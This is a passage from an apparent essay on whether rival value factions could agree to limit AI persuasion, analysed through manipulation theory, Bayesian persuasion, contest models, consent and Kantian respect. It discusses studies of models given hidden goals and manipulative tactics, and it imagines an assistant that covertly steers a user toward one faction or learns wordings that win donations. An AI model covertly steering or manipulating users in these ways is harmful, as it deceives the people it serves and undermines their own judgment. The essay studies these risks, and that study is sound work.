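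A rule against selective emphasis is hard to apply to advocates, since every advocate emphasises some things over others. The guidelines treat a persuasive essay written at a user's request as honest, because the user and the AI both know that it doesn't express the AI's own view. The factions could likewise let an AI choose its material freely when Ingrid knows it is arguing for growth, but not when she takes it to be neutral.

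Exploiting a weakness is also hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent survive than when told that 10 percent die. A surgeon has to use one framing or the other, so some defenders of this practice see nothing manipulative in choosing deliberately. The entry replies that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. This seems right, so a clause on means would have to cover how an AI chooses its wording as well as the wording itself.

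A ban on all rhetoric would go too far. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia studied 3,051 debates from an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. Conceding a point and showing empathy were the only strategies that significantly predicted a change of mind, while replies labelled as using logic and evidence did slightly worse than others. In their model, people read the same evidence differently because they start from different background assumptions, such as how far to trust the source. A concession brings those assumptions closer together, so the evidence can count for both sides. If so, an AI that begins by granting Ingrid that wild places matter is helping her reason. But the findings are only correlations, and an AI model labelled the strategies, with limited human checking. An AI could also produce concessions that nobody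 in the growth faction believes. The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule those out, because he thinks persuaders in a democracy should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share.

A clause that restricts the means of persuasion may give the factions little protection. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States. They used two versions of the model, each with a hidden goal. The first was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. The second was not told to use those tactics and was ordered not to deceive anyone. On public policy, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8 percent of the second version's. Both versions changed more minds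 than a set of written cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

So a pact that removed these tactics might not change the number of political conversions much. The tactics did seem to matter on other topics, where the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening people's views about an investment and at reversing their preference between two food supplements. A clause against such tactics is still worth having, because people object to manipulation whether or not it works, but a faction that mainly fears losing members shouldn't expect it to help much.

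### True information chosen by an opponent

Even a completely honest opponent can gain by choosing what Ingrid finds out. Economists call the purest form of this Bayesian persuasion, named after Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Cheng and You (2025) explain the theory, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. In the theory, a sender commits in advance to a way of producing information. A perfectly rational receiver, who knows exactly what method the sender chose, sees the result and acts on it.

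Suppose Ingrid will vote to open a moon to mining only if she thinks its ice caves have at least a 50 percent chance of surviving. She initially puts that chance at 30 percent, which is the right estimate given what anyone knows. Without further information she votes no, but if a full investigation settled the matter, she would have a 30 percent chance of voting yes.

The growth faction's AI instead designs a less thorough survey. If the caves would survive, the survey always comes back favourable. If they wouldn't, it still comes back favourable three times in seven. The chance of a favourable result is then

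0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and in exactly half of those cases the caves would survive. On seeing a favourable result, Ingrid correctly raises her estimate to 50 percent and votes yes. On seeing an unfavourable one, she correctly lowers it to zero. The AI has doubled the chance of her vote from 30 to 60 percent. It told no lies and exploited no bias, and she knew its motive and method from the start. Her average estimate hasn't moved either, since 0.6 × 50 percent is still 30 percent. The AI has only arranged for her doubts to fall where they don't affect her vote.

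The real flood is worse for Ingrid than this idealised case because she doesn't know how the AI chose its forty facts, so she can't properly discount them for what it may have left out. A ban on deception does little to prevent this. Her limited time is also hard to count as a weakness that the AI exploits, since every long book takes advantage of the same limit. This gap in the agreement matters because, in the contests with expert humans, the number of claims an AI made seemed to account for most of its advantage.

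A duty of candour would help more. Anthropic gives its models a weak duty to volunteer useful information and a stronger duty not to deceive. The pact could strengthen the first duty: "An AI that argues for one faction will, whenever a member of the other asks, give the strongest considerations against its case." Ingrid could then ask what the forty facts left out. The duty would help less with the survey of the moon, where the AI withheld nothing but chose an investigation that left the important question partly unanswered. It would also work better for facts than for values, because the factions disagree about which moral considerations are strong.

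### Judging by where the listener ends up

Another approach is to judge persuasion by its result, whatever the method. The clause might read: "Neither faction will use AI to move the other's members away from what they would conclude through idealised deliberation." Idealised deliberation is the process of thought and discussion whose conclusions a person would endorse as her own.

In principle, this rule captures much of what people fear from AI persuasion. It would allow the chosen argument if careful thought would have led Ingrid to accept it, and it would ban a flood of facts that led her to a conclusion she would have rejected after careful thought. In practice, the factions would disagree about every case. The growth faction believes that Ingrid would come to favor growth if she thought about it for long enough, so in its view converting her to growth could not break the agreement.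 The preservation faction believes the opposite. An arbitrator who knew what she would conclude could resolve the dispute, but would also know a good deal about which faction was right.

Idealised deliberation may lead Ingrid to different settled views, depending on which arguments she hears first. If so, an AI could choose which view she reaches by choosing the order of the arguments, and the clause would not rule this out.

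The clause would also permit trickery that happens to lead her to the right conclusion. The friends who secretly arranged for the drinker to see articles about alcohol moved him towards a conclusion he already accepted, but he still had reason to resent what they did.

Laws tend to use a more observable effect. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They distinguish this harmful outcome from the harm in the process itself, which they think manipulation always involves because it undermines a person's ability to decide for herself. A test for harmful outcomes would be little use to the preservation faction. Ingrid may be as healthy, rich and contented after converting as she was before. Her faction has lost her support for untouched planets,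 but ordinary measures of harm to Ingrid would not include that loss.

### Limiting speed, volume and model strength

Limits on power would avoid these arguments because they would apply to things the factions could count. Hackenburg and colleagues have in effect tested a clause like this: "An AI that argues for one faction will wait about 90 seconds before each reply to a member of the other, keep its replies to about 50 words, and use no personal data about that member." The first two limits are close to those in their slowdown experiment.

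The slowed AI lost its lead over the coached debaters but still moved people by nearly 10 points. There are few elite debaters, and each can talk with only a few people at a time, while a slowed AI could talk with a million preservationists at once. The factions would therefore need to limit the number of conversations as well, or accept that each faction could use an AI as persuasive as an elite debater on every member of the other side.

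Limits on model strength look less promising. Cheng and You trained a very small language model to persuade by choosing what information to reveal, and it became about as good at this as much larger ones. The listeners were other AI models, so the result may not carry over to people, but it suggests that a cap on size would miss small models with specialised training. The case for banning personalisation is also mixed. Susser's team regard manipulation as more worrying the more closely it targets an individual's vulnerabilities, but Akbulut's team describe conflicting evidence on whether tailored messages persuade people any better. A ban might remove something people resent without preventing many members from being won over by the other side.

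Limits on speed and volume most hurt people who want to learn. If Ingrid asks a detailed question about how settlers would protect alien ice caves, fifty words won't be enough to answer it. The limits also don't stop the AI from lying to her slowly, and no sensible limit would stop an assistant from leaning slightly one way for years. The factions could let her lift the limits for a conversation she has started, but the clause would then depend partly on consent.

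### Consent and core values

A clause on consent could read: "No AI that works for one faction will try to persuade a member of the other unless she has asked it to, knowing whom it works for and what it will try to make her believe." This rightly allows persuasion that a person knowingly requests. It also rightly stops Ingrid's assistant from steering her toward the other faction, because she asked it for help with her life and never agreed to let it recruit her.

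The second half of the clause matters as much as the first. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the AI label did little on its own, probably because 98 to 99 percent of participants knew they were talking to an AI whether or not they saw the label. Telling people the chatbot's aim and showing them its instructions cut the average shift in their views from about 13 points to 6.3. People given this information also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. The participants hadn't asked for the conversation, so the study tested knowledge rather than consent. A warning may also lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

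The hidden-influence account doesn't cover the remaining 6.3 points. The chatbot still persuaded people when its aim was in the open, presumably because it still gave them a great deal of information in a short time. A consent clause would permit that whenever Ingrid asks for it, perhaps rightly, since adults may choose to hear a strong case they can't fully check. But agreeing to hear the best case for growth isn't the same as agreeing to hear forty facts that nobody could check before tomorrow's vote, so the duty of candour would still be useful.

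The clause wrongly forbids sound arguments that Ingrid would have valued but didn't know to ask for. If she has never heard that a preserved planet might one day be destroyed by its own star, she won't request the growth faction's case on that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a related example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments after being told they are unwelcome. He is a nuisance, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone. A consent clause treats AI systems that behave like him the same way it treats a hidden campaign.

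The last option is to protect only the convictions that define each faction: "Neither faction will use AI to change what the other's members value for its own sake. Persuasion about facts, policies and candidates remains free." This clause would barely restrict either side's ordinary politics, so it might be the easiest to agree to. It also protects the values that members would have most reason to regret losing if they were converted.

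A faction can defeat its opponents without changing their values. The survey of the moon won Ingrid's vote even though she cared about ice caves as much as before. An AI could also persuade her that preservation is hopeless, or that her faction's leaders are corrupt, and she might stop donating without changing her mind about what matters. The flood would also be allowed, because it consists entirely of facts. The request and the film would be ruled out, as would any AI tutor that gave a full account of the growth faction's ethics.

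The boundary between values and everything else is also unclear. "An empty galaxy contains nobody who could enjoy it" is a statement of fact, but it is central to the growth faction's moral case. Persuasion on one side of the boundary can also change views on the other, as it did in Lyu's second experiment, where the effects of persuasion about moral dilemmas extended to views on social policy.

### Wording that the factions could apply

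The lines that come closest to describing what is wrong with AI persuasion are the hardest to apply. An arbitrator could count words or look for a request in a transcript. She would find it much harder to decide whether an emotion was fitting, and she could not find out what Ingrid would conclude after idealised deliberation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, so the factions can't wait for an agreed definition.

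The factions may not need an exact definition of manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is good enough if it picks out the forms a government should regulate. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Susser and colleagues think manipulation happens only when the attempt succeeds, but this is very hard to establish for any one person, so they focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A pact that banned such practices wouldn't require anyone to prove why a particular person changed their mind.

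Anthropic's guidelines for its AI models mostly rely on judgement, but they contain a few prohibitions that the models should never break, however compelling the argument for doing so. Anthropic accepts that these will sometimes give the wrong answer, because it thinks reliability matters more than being right in a few unusual cases. Each faction has the same reason to want some of the agreement's rules to be absolute, since an opponent with a persuasive AI will be good at arguing for exceptions.

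A breach shouldn't require intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists intent as one of four features to consider in identifying manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm, and Susser's team require it. But suppose the company behind Ingrid's assistant, an ally of the growth faction, rewards the system whenever users donate to growth causes. The system might try many ways of wording its answers and keep those that bring in donations, without anyone choosing to mislead her. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others by being reckless about how they get what they want. On that view, the company is responsible if it didn't take care to find out what its system was doing.

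The most workable pact would combine several of these limits. Its main rule would be consent, so an AI advocate could speak to the other side's members only if they consulted it first. It would have to disclose whom it works for and its goal, answer at a human pace unless the person asked for more, tell no lies, and give the strongest points against its own case on request. General-purpose assistants must not favour either faction, even unintentionally. Films, books and speeches that are the same for everybody would still be allowed, even if AI helped to make them.

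This would ban the leaning assistant and the uninvited flood, and allow the film and the request. An honest advocate could still choose true information well when Ingrid has asked to hear it. The pact would also ban the chosen argument if the AI brought it to her uninvited, which is a loss when the argument is sound. The loss is limited because the pact restricts only AI, so any growth supporter who knows the argument can still tell her.

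## When both factions gain from restraint

A faction should sign a pact only if it expects to do better with it than without it, when both sides would use AI to persuade. Economists often model such struggles as contests, in which rivals spend resources to win shares of a prize. A simple contest model shows what each faction would win and spend without a pact, and therefore which terms it could accept.

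### When persuasion costs something

Suppose the factions compete for influence over the future worth *V* in total. The growth faction puts effort *x* into AI persuasion and the preservation faction puts in *y*, both counted in the same units as *V*. The growth faction's AI is *a* times as effective per unit of effort, so the growth faction's share of the influence is

*ax*/(*ax* + *y*),

and the preservation faction gets the rest. If each side spends 10 and *a* is 3, the growth faction gets 30/40, or three quarters.

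Each faction wants to have as much as possible left after paying for its effort. The growth faction should therefore keep adding effort until one more unit would bring in only one more unit of influence. That happens when

*aVy*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1.

The same reasoning for the preservation faction gives

*aVx*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1.

Both equations can hold only if *x* = *y*, so the factions spend the same amount however unequal their AI systems are. Replacing *y* with *x* in either equation gives

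*x* = *y* = *aV*/(1 + *a*)².

The growth faction's share is then *a*/(1 + *a*). After subtracting its costs, it keeps *a*²*V*/(1 + *a*)², and the preservation faction keeps *V*/(1 + *a*)². Here are the results for several values of *a*, as percentages of *V*:

| Growth AI's advantage (*a*) | Growth's share of influence | Spending by each faction | Growth keeps | Preservation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
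| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 24 | 36 | 16 |
| 2 | 67 | 22 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 | 75 | 19 | 56 | 6 |
| 9 | 90 | 9 | 81 | 1 |

When the two AI systems are equally good, each faction spends a quarter of *V* and ends up with half the influence, which it would have had without spending anything. Together they waste half of everything at stake, as with the opposed donations in Ord's example. A truce that leaves each side with half the influence doubles what each keeps.

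The growth faction will accept an even truce as long as *a*²/(1 + *a*)² is less than one half, which holds until *a* reaches 1 + √2, or about 2.4. If *a* is 3, it keeps about 56 percent of *V* by fighting, so it will refuse an even split. But fighting still wastes 37.5 percent of *V*, so both factions do better under any split that gives the growth faction between 56.25 and 93.75 percent. Under a 60/40 split, for example, the growth faction gets 60 percent instead of 56, and the preservation faction gets 40 percent instead of 6.

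The AI systems in Hackenburg's experiments shifted people's opinions nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did, and about 2.7 times as far as ordinary online workers did. Opinion shifts on a 100-point scale aren't the same as *a*, but as a rough comparison they suggest that 2.4 is a wide gap. The gap between two factions that both have access to leading AI models would probably be smaller.

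An even truce is also simpler to arrange than a 60/40 split. If the factions start with equal influence and both stop persuading, they stay equal, so the growth faction must get its extra 10 percent some other way. Ord suggests using side payments in such cases. For example, if two people work together on a project that one of them values more, that person can compensate the other by redirecting some donations to the other's favourite charity. The preservation faction could likewise give up its claim to some galaxies, support a bill the growth faction cares about, or let the growth faction's AI hold more conversations than its own.

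Such concessions are easiest to make when one side cares a lot about something that hardly matters to the other. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc worries that these opportunities are disappearing. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc argues that as people's views on religion, culture and the environment line up with their party, fewer issues remain on which one side could give way without losing much.

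The formula for the shares has some support from a theory of how people weigh evidence. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) imagine a court that hears from a plaintiff and a defendant, each of whom spends money to find evidence. The court updates by Bayes' rule, using the ratio of the strengths of the two sides' evidence. The resulting probability of a guilty verdict has the same form as the growth faction's share. The theory assumes that the court takes the evidence at face value, regardless of who paid for it. That assumption seems reasonable for someone who doesn't know that her assistant works for a faction, but less so if she knows.

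Other assumptions lead to a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2015) analyses one version, in which each side's best level of effort doesn't depend on the other's. The exact figures in the table therefore shouldn't be taken too seriously. But evenly matched rivals still waste all their effort in that version, so an even truce would still help both.

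### When persuasion is almost free

In this model, the waste doesn't shrink at first as AI makes persuasion cheaper. If the price of effort halves for both factions, each buys twice as much persuasion and spends the same amount as before, because the shares depend only on how the two efforts compare. Spending falls only when there is no more persuasion to buy, for instance because everyone has already heard as much as they are willing to listen to.

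The estimate Simon cites suggests that attention is still expensive for campaigns that have to find their audience, but a faction whose AI already runs on people's phones wouldn't have to pay for it. We can therefore suppose that both factions can send people as much persuasion as they will listen to, at no cost.

There is now no waste for a truce to avoid. With equally good AI systems, each faction gets half the influence with or without a truce. If *a* is 3, the growth faction gets 75 percent by persuading, and a truce that gives it any other share makes one of the factions worse off. Factions that care only about how much influence they have, and value every unit equally, therefore cannot both gain from a truce. Both can gain if at least one of them dislikes risk, or if they think manipulating people is bad in itself.

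Risk matters because many contests are winner-take-all. If a majority vote will decide whether to settle other galaxies, 51 percent may be as good as 100. Cheap persuasion could make the result very hard to predict. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models two rival elites that take turns in power. Each needs a majority to carry out its policies, and whichever is in power can pay to shift public opinion. When persuasion is expensive, the elite in power can protect its policy by building so much support that its rival won't pay to reverse it.

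Suppose a policy is worth 1 to the rival and shifting a fraction *d* of the public costs 10*d*². The rival will pay for a shift of up to about 0.32, because 10 × 0.32² is roughly 1. A policy with 82 percent support is therefore safe, since the rival would have to bring support down to 50 percent. If the cost falls below 4*d*², the rival can afford to overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations, cheap persuasion moves opinion towards an even split, where whoever is in power can easily change which side has the majority. An irreversible decision made under these conditions might depend mostly on which faction had the last chance to persuade people.

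The factions can avoid that gamble by agreeing to divide the influence. A faction would prefer this if it values the second half of the influence less than the first. Suppose the value of influence to a faction grows with its square root, so that four times as much influence is only twice as good. A guaranteed half is then worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while an even chance of everything or nothing is worth 0.5. This faction would accept as little as a quarter of the influence to avoid the gamble. A faction with linear values, for which twice as much influence is always twice as good, values both options at 0.5, so it is indifferent between them.

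Some factions might want the gamble. Tomasik imagines someone who believes that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To that person, an even chance of getting all the matter in the reachable universe is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half of it. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

Square-root values give the same figures as the costly contest. A faction with a 75 percent chance of winning everything would accept 0.75², or 56 percent, for certain, which is also what the growth faction keeps after spending enough to reach a 75 percent share. An even truce therefore suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 71 percent chance of winning. Factions that dislike risk more would accept one even with a higher chance of winning. Forethought's essay on early deals gives an example in which two great powers care only about the order of magnitude of what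 they control, and the winner gets 10,000 units while the loser gets 1. An even split then suits both as long as each has at least about an 8 percent chance of winning.

The growth faction probably can't count on this kind of gain. If the number of happy lives is what matters, as in Bostrom's argument, a second galaxy full of them is worth as much as the first. The preservation faction might be nearly satisfied once a few examples of every kind of world are safe, or it might think that each ruined planet is as great a loss as the last. If it takes the second view, both factions have linear values, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes gains from trade as especially unlikely in that case.

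One cautious faction is enough to make a deal possible. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which works because customers dislike risks that hardly bother the insurer. Suppose each faction has an even chance of winning all the influence. A growth faction with linear values would then need at least half the influence to accept a deal, while a preservation faction with square-root values would accept anything above a quarter. A 60/40 split in favour of growth leaves both better off. An even split would give all the gain to the preservation faction, so the growth faction would have little reason to agree to it.

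Even factions that don't mind risk may gain if they care about different things. Tomasik's example is a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100, each expects 50. If they instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, each side might value the outcome at about 60. A similar deal between the growth and preservation factions would divide up the universe and so remove much of the reason to convert anyone. It would also be a much bigger agreement than a pact on persuasion.

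### The cost of manipulation itself

Both factions might also object to manipulation regardless of who wins. Suppose each regards a campaign of mutual manipulation as a loss equal to 10 percent of *V*, in addition to any effect on its influence. If persuasion is free and their AI systems are equally good, each expects 40 percent of *V* without a pact and 50 percent with one, so both gain from the pact whatever their attitude to risk.

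This works less well when one side is stronger. If *a* is 3, the growth faction gives up 25 percent of the total influence by accepting an even truce. It will sign only if it considers the manipulation at least as bad as losing a quarter of everything at stake. Some people object to manipulation that strongly, but a faction that believes trillions of future lives depend on its victory may not.

Tomasik explains why people might object to being converted even if they would be content afterwards. He borrows the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. In the same way, changing someone's values by underhanded means harms their current values. Tomasik concludes that two lobby groups using such methods would both benefit from cancelling some of their efforts.

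He takes a different view of open argument. A campaigner who persuades with facts and clear reasoning does a service to people who are open to changing their minds. Two groups that improve the debate may be right to continue even if their efforts cancel out in the short run. So how much the factions gain depends on what the pact covers. A ban on hidden steering could benefit both, while a ban on all persuasion would also take away open argument, which many members of both would miss.

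### When a faction should refuse

A faction that expects to win easily should turn down an even truce, unless it strongly dislikes risk or manipulation. The danger is that both factions will expect to win, and at least one will be wrong.

If persuasion uses up resources, the pact can hold even when both factions are fairly overconfident. Suppose each expects to get 70 percent of the influence. After subtracting what it would spend on the contest, each expects to keep 0.7², or 49 percent of *V*, so both still narrowly prefer an even truce. The same holds for factions with square-root values that each see a 70 percent chance of winning everything. But if persuasion uses no resources and values are linear, each insists on 70 percent, and no division can satisfy both. In that case, any overconfidence prevents a deal unless the factions also want to avoid manipulation.

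Pelc's surveys suggest that this kind of confidence may not stop many ordinary people from making a deal. In 2024, he asked about 4,300 Americans whether they would redirect a $100 donation from their own side to a shared cause if an opponent did the same. In the first survey, 86 percent agreed to such a deal over party politics and 73 percent over abortion. Only 12 to 14 percent said their main reservation was that they thought their own side's organisations were more effective. About twice as many said they didn't trust the other person to keep the deal.

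These answers were hypothetical, and little was at stake. In the second survey, which Pelc ran just before the presidential election, 88 percent of moderate partisans accepted a deal over party politics, compared with 78 percent of strong partisans. The leaders who would negotiate for a value faction are likely to be strong partisans, and perhaps more confident than anyone in the survey. Still, most strong partisans accepted the deal, which is encouraging.

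A faction might also refuse because it believes that it is right and that truth has the advantage in open argument. Skaperdas and Vaidya's theory helps to test this belief by dividing *a* into two parts: how much more evidence a given effort produces for the side that is right, and the odds the audience gave that side before hearing anything. If the audience starts out neutral, refusing an even truce is justified only if truth makes a side's effort more than 2.4 times as productive. If the audience starts out 3 to 1 against the truth, a threefold advantage in evidence only brings *a* back to 1. The growth faction would be arguing with committed preservationists, so the audience's starting odds matter here.

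The side that is right can also be outspent. In this theory, if it produces evidence twice as efficiently as its opponent, the opponent can match it by spending twice as much. Skaperdas and Vaidya see no particular reason to expect the side that is right to spend more.

Experiments give the belief some support on matters of fact. Costello's team saw large changes of mind more often when AI argued against conspiracy theories than when it argued for them. But *Convergence and Compromise* warns that wrong views on non-moral questions may sometimes spread better than right ones, and that some ideas might be so catchy that merely considering them makes people very likely to adopt them. The belief is even less likely to hold in moral disputes. The essay argues that if there is an objectively correct morality, most people would probably find it strange and might not want to act on it. If there isn't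 one, neither faction can expect the truth to help its basic values win.

Even if truth has the advantage in open argument, that is a poor reason to reject a pact that still allows open argument. A faction that is right should welcome a ban on lies and hidden steering, since a faction that is wrong could use them to catch up. It would have more reason to seek a narrower pact without the consent rule discussed earlier, because that rule would stop its AI from bringing sound arguments to people who hadn't asked for them.

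### Signing before anyone knows who is stronger

An even truce between equals can become unacceptable to one faction within months if its AI improves quickly. The total gain from a pact is also likely to shrink. Suppose persuasion uses up resources and the factions currently have equally good AI, so a pact would save them half of *V*. Next year, one of them will pull ahead and could win 90 percent of the influence, but nobody knows which. A pact signed then would save only 18 percent of *V*, and the stronger side would demand at least 81 percent of the influence.

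Forethought's essay on early deals shows that this is part of a general pattern. The gains from a deal are greatest when the odds are even, and they fall faster and faster as the odds become more lopsided. In the example of the two great powers, the gains fall from 9,800 units at even odds to about 6,000 when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and to fewer than 900 at 99 percent. If both sides estimate the odds sensibly, today's estimate is the average of what they might believe tomorrow. New information can therefore move the odds either way, but on average it reduces the gains.

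The stronger side may still want to wait, because delay could improve its bargaining position. According to the essay, the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now. Waiting destroys some of the gains, so signing now leaves enough to compensate the stronger side and still make the weaker one better off. This is correct in theory, but it requires the weaker faction to admit its weakness, and Tomasik doubts that factions like doing so.

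If persuasion uses no resources and the factions have linear values, the argument for haste changes. Their only gain comes from avoiding manipulation, and that gain is just as large after one of them pulls ahead. But by waiting, they lose the chance to agree on even terms. While neither knows who will be stronger, both expect half the influence, so they can sign an even truce without giving anything up. Once the growth faction knows it would get 75 percent, it will want something in return for stopping.

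Negotiations may not finish in time. Christiano pointed out that people prefer to discuss their values at a comfortable pace, while the competition between them goes as fast as it can. He suggested a minimal first agreement, in which both sides cut themselves off from news of who is winning until they have worked out a better one. He also suggested waiting until the competition is over and then dividing the resources according to a careful prediction of what the two sides would have agreed to beforehand.

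Rival factions would find it hard to stay ignorant of whose AI is more persuasive. Researchers regularly publish comparisons of how persuasive different models are, and a faction could easily run its own tests in secret. If the preservation faction suddenly becomes eager for a truce that binds both sides equally, the growth faction may suspect that its rival has tested both systems and found its own less persuasive. An offer would be more convincing if it came before either side had a system worth testing.

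Growing wealth is another reason to sign early. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that as people become extremely rich, they will satisfy most of their ordinary wants and spend the rest on whatever they can never get enough of. Their remaining preferences would be close to linear in wealth, so they would be less averse to gambling. Factions that would accept a guaranteed half today might risk everything in a much richer world.

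Forethought suggests safeguards such as expiry dates to limit the harm from deals that people sign before they have thought enough. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But an expiry date gives each side a reason to build up its strength for the next round of negotiations, which for a persuasion pact would mean building more persuasive AI. The worst time for the pact to lapse would be just before an irreversible decision.

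Signing a persuasion pact too early also seems less dangerous than dividing the galaxies too early. A faction that gives away galaxies may realise later that it badly undervalued them, whereas one that gives up some kinds of persuasion can still change its mind about almost everything, including what it wants the galaxies for. The pact could do harm by keeping good arguments from people, but its members would have more chances to notice and correct the mistake.

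### Telling a trade from a threat

The growth faction might offer to stop persuading preservationists in return for payment. Whether this is a fair trade or extortion depends on what the faction would do if nobody could pay it to stop.

Suppose a campaign would cost the growth faction 10 and win it influence worth 15 from the preservation faction. The growth faction would run it for its own reasons and come out 5 ahead. If the preservation faction pays it 8 to stop, they make an ordinary trade in which the growth faction gains 8 instead of 5 and the preservation faction loses 8 instead of 15.

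Now suppose the campaign would win influence worth only 6. The growth faction would lose 4 by running it, so it has no reason to. But if it convinces the preservation faction that it will run the campaign anyway unless it receives 5, the preservation faction would rather lose 5 than 6. The offer sounds the same as before, but now it leaves the preservation faction worse off than no offer would.

*Convergence and Compromise* makes much the same distinction. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whatever he decides, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. That comparison is too broad a test for rival factions, because the preservation faction might well prefer a world without the growth faction even when the two are trading fairly. A better test is whether the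 offer itself left the preservation faction worse off.

Many real offers would mix trade and extortion. A growth faction that planned a modest campaign might build a system ten times as large as it needed, to get a better price for shutting it down. Payment for giving up the modest campaign would be part of a trade, and the rest would be extortion. The preservation faction would struggle to tell how much of the system its rival had meant to use, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust in a more hostile setting. The factions could reduce the problem by basing their terms only on systems that each was already using on some date before the talks began. They could also agree that neither will pay the other, though a faction could still build a larger system to demand looser limits for itself.

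Refusing to give in to threats has its own risks. A faction that makes threats may carry some of them out to make later ones credible, manipulating people even though this leaves the faction itself worse off. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that on moral views that give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones, carrying out even a small number of threats could destroy most of the value of the future. That warning is about threats far worse than an unwanted persuasion campaign, but superpersuasion could make persuasion a more serious threat if a faction used it to turn people against whatever they cared about most.

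The essay also suggests that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose resources to people who make them. Something similar happens in the contest model even without threats. If the preservation faction refuses on principle to use AI persuasion, *y* is zero, and the growth faction can take almost all the influence with very little effort. The preservation faction then has no campaign to give up in exchange for restraint. It would have to offer something else, or convince the growth faction that it already owes its opponents restraint.

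## Whether respect for opponents requires restraint

If the growth faction already owes preservationists restraint, it can't fairly charge them for it, any more than a pickpocket can charge people for leaving their wallets alone. A simple argument for such a duty goes like this:

1. Respecting people means letting their values answer to their own judgment.
2. Powerful AI persuasion makes their values answer to the persuader's aims.
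3. So using it on opponents fails to respect them.

This argument does not depend on who would win or what a pact would save, so it applies even to a faction that would lose by holding back. It also applies to each faction separately, though it is harder to say whether one side still has a duty to hold back if the other cheats.

### Treating someone's reason as a tool

The idea of respect in this argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who held in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that we must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". By humanity he meant the capacity to choose one's own ends by reasoning.

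Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, tests an action by whether the other person could possibly agree to what you are doing to her. To agree, she has to know what is going on and have some power over it. If your action works only because she lacks that knowledge or power, you are using her as a mere means.

Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it next week, but intends to keep it. The lender can't agree to this, because she doesn't know his plan. If she sees through him and hands over the money anyway, she has made him a gift. She still hasn't agreed to be deceived, because he can't deceive her with a promise she knows is false.

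Ingrid's assistant, which leans towards growth, fails the test in the same way. If she knew about the lean and kept using it, she would be consulting an advocate rather than taking neutral advice. Korsgaard describes a deceiver as working another person's reason like a machine, looking for the levers that produce the right result. That almost literally describes an AI system that tries thousands of phrasings and keeps the ones that convert people.

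The test doesn't depend on whether Ingrid would mind. Korsgaard imagines a thief who steals something its owner was planning to give him. The owner may not be annoyed, but the thief has still used her. Likewise, an assistant wrongs Ingrid if it secretly steers her to a view, even one she would have reached anyway. The growth faction therefore can't defend hidden steering by saying she would have come to agree eventually, even if that is true.

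Kant's own standard is stricter than any agreement the factions would sign. As Korsgaard reads him, it is wrong to tidy up an anecdote, or stress one point over another, to make sure you get the reaction you want. Most campaigners do this several times a day, and most people do it when talking with their families.

### Respect and the duty to argue

For Kant and Korsgaard, letting people's values answer to their own judgment is compatible with engaging them about those values. Korsgaard writes that if you think someone is doing wrong, you may try to convince her by argument, though not by tricks or force. Kant thought we should assume there is some truth in a mistaken person's judgment and look for it.

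Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that declining to argue with someone can itself be an insult. In his example, a professor on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation stops at a diner, where a pregnant waitress tells him that she will refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. Although he is about to present the relevant evidence to academics, the professor decides that she cannot weigh it and says nothing. Galley considers this paternalistic. He thinks the professor should have assumed that she had made an error that reasons might correct, instead of treating her as a lost cause.

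A growth faction would insult preservationists in the same way if it kept its AI away from them because it thought them too irrational to argue with. Preservation leaders would also insult their own members if they wanted a pact because they doubted those members could handle the growth faction's arguments. But Galley objects only to silence that comes from distrust of the listener. A faction might hold back its AI because it distrusts the AI, and its human members could keep arguing. So his objection does not refute the first premise, as long as respecting someone's judgment includes giving them something to judge.

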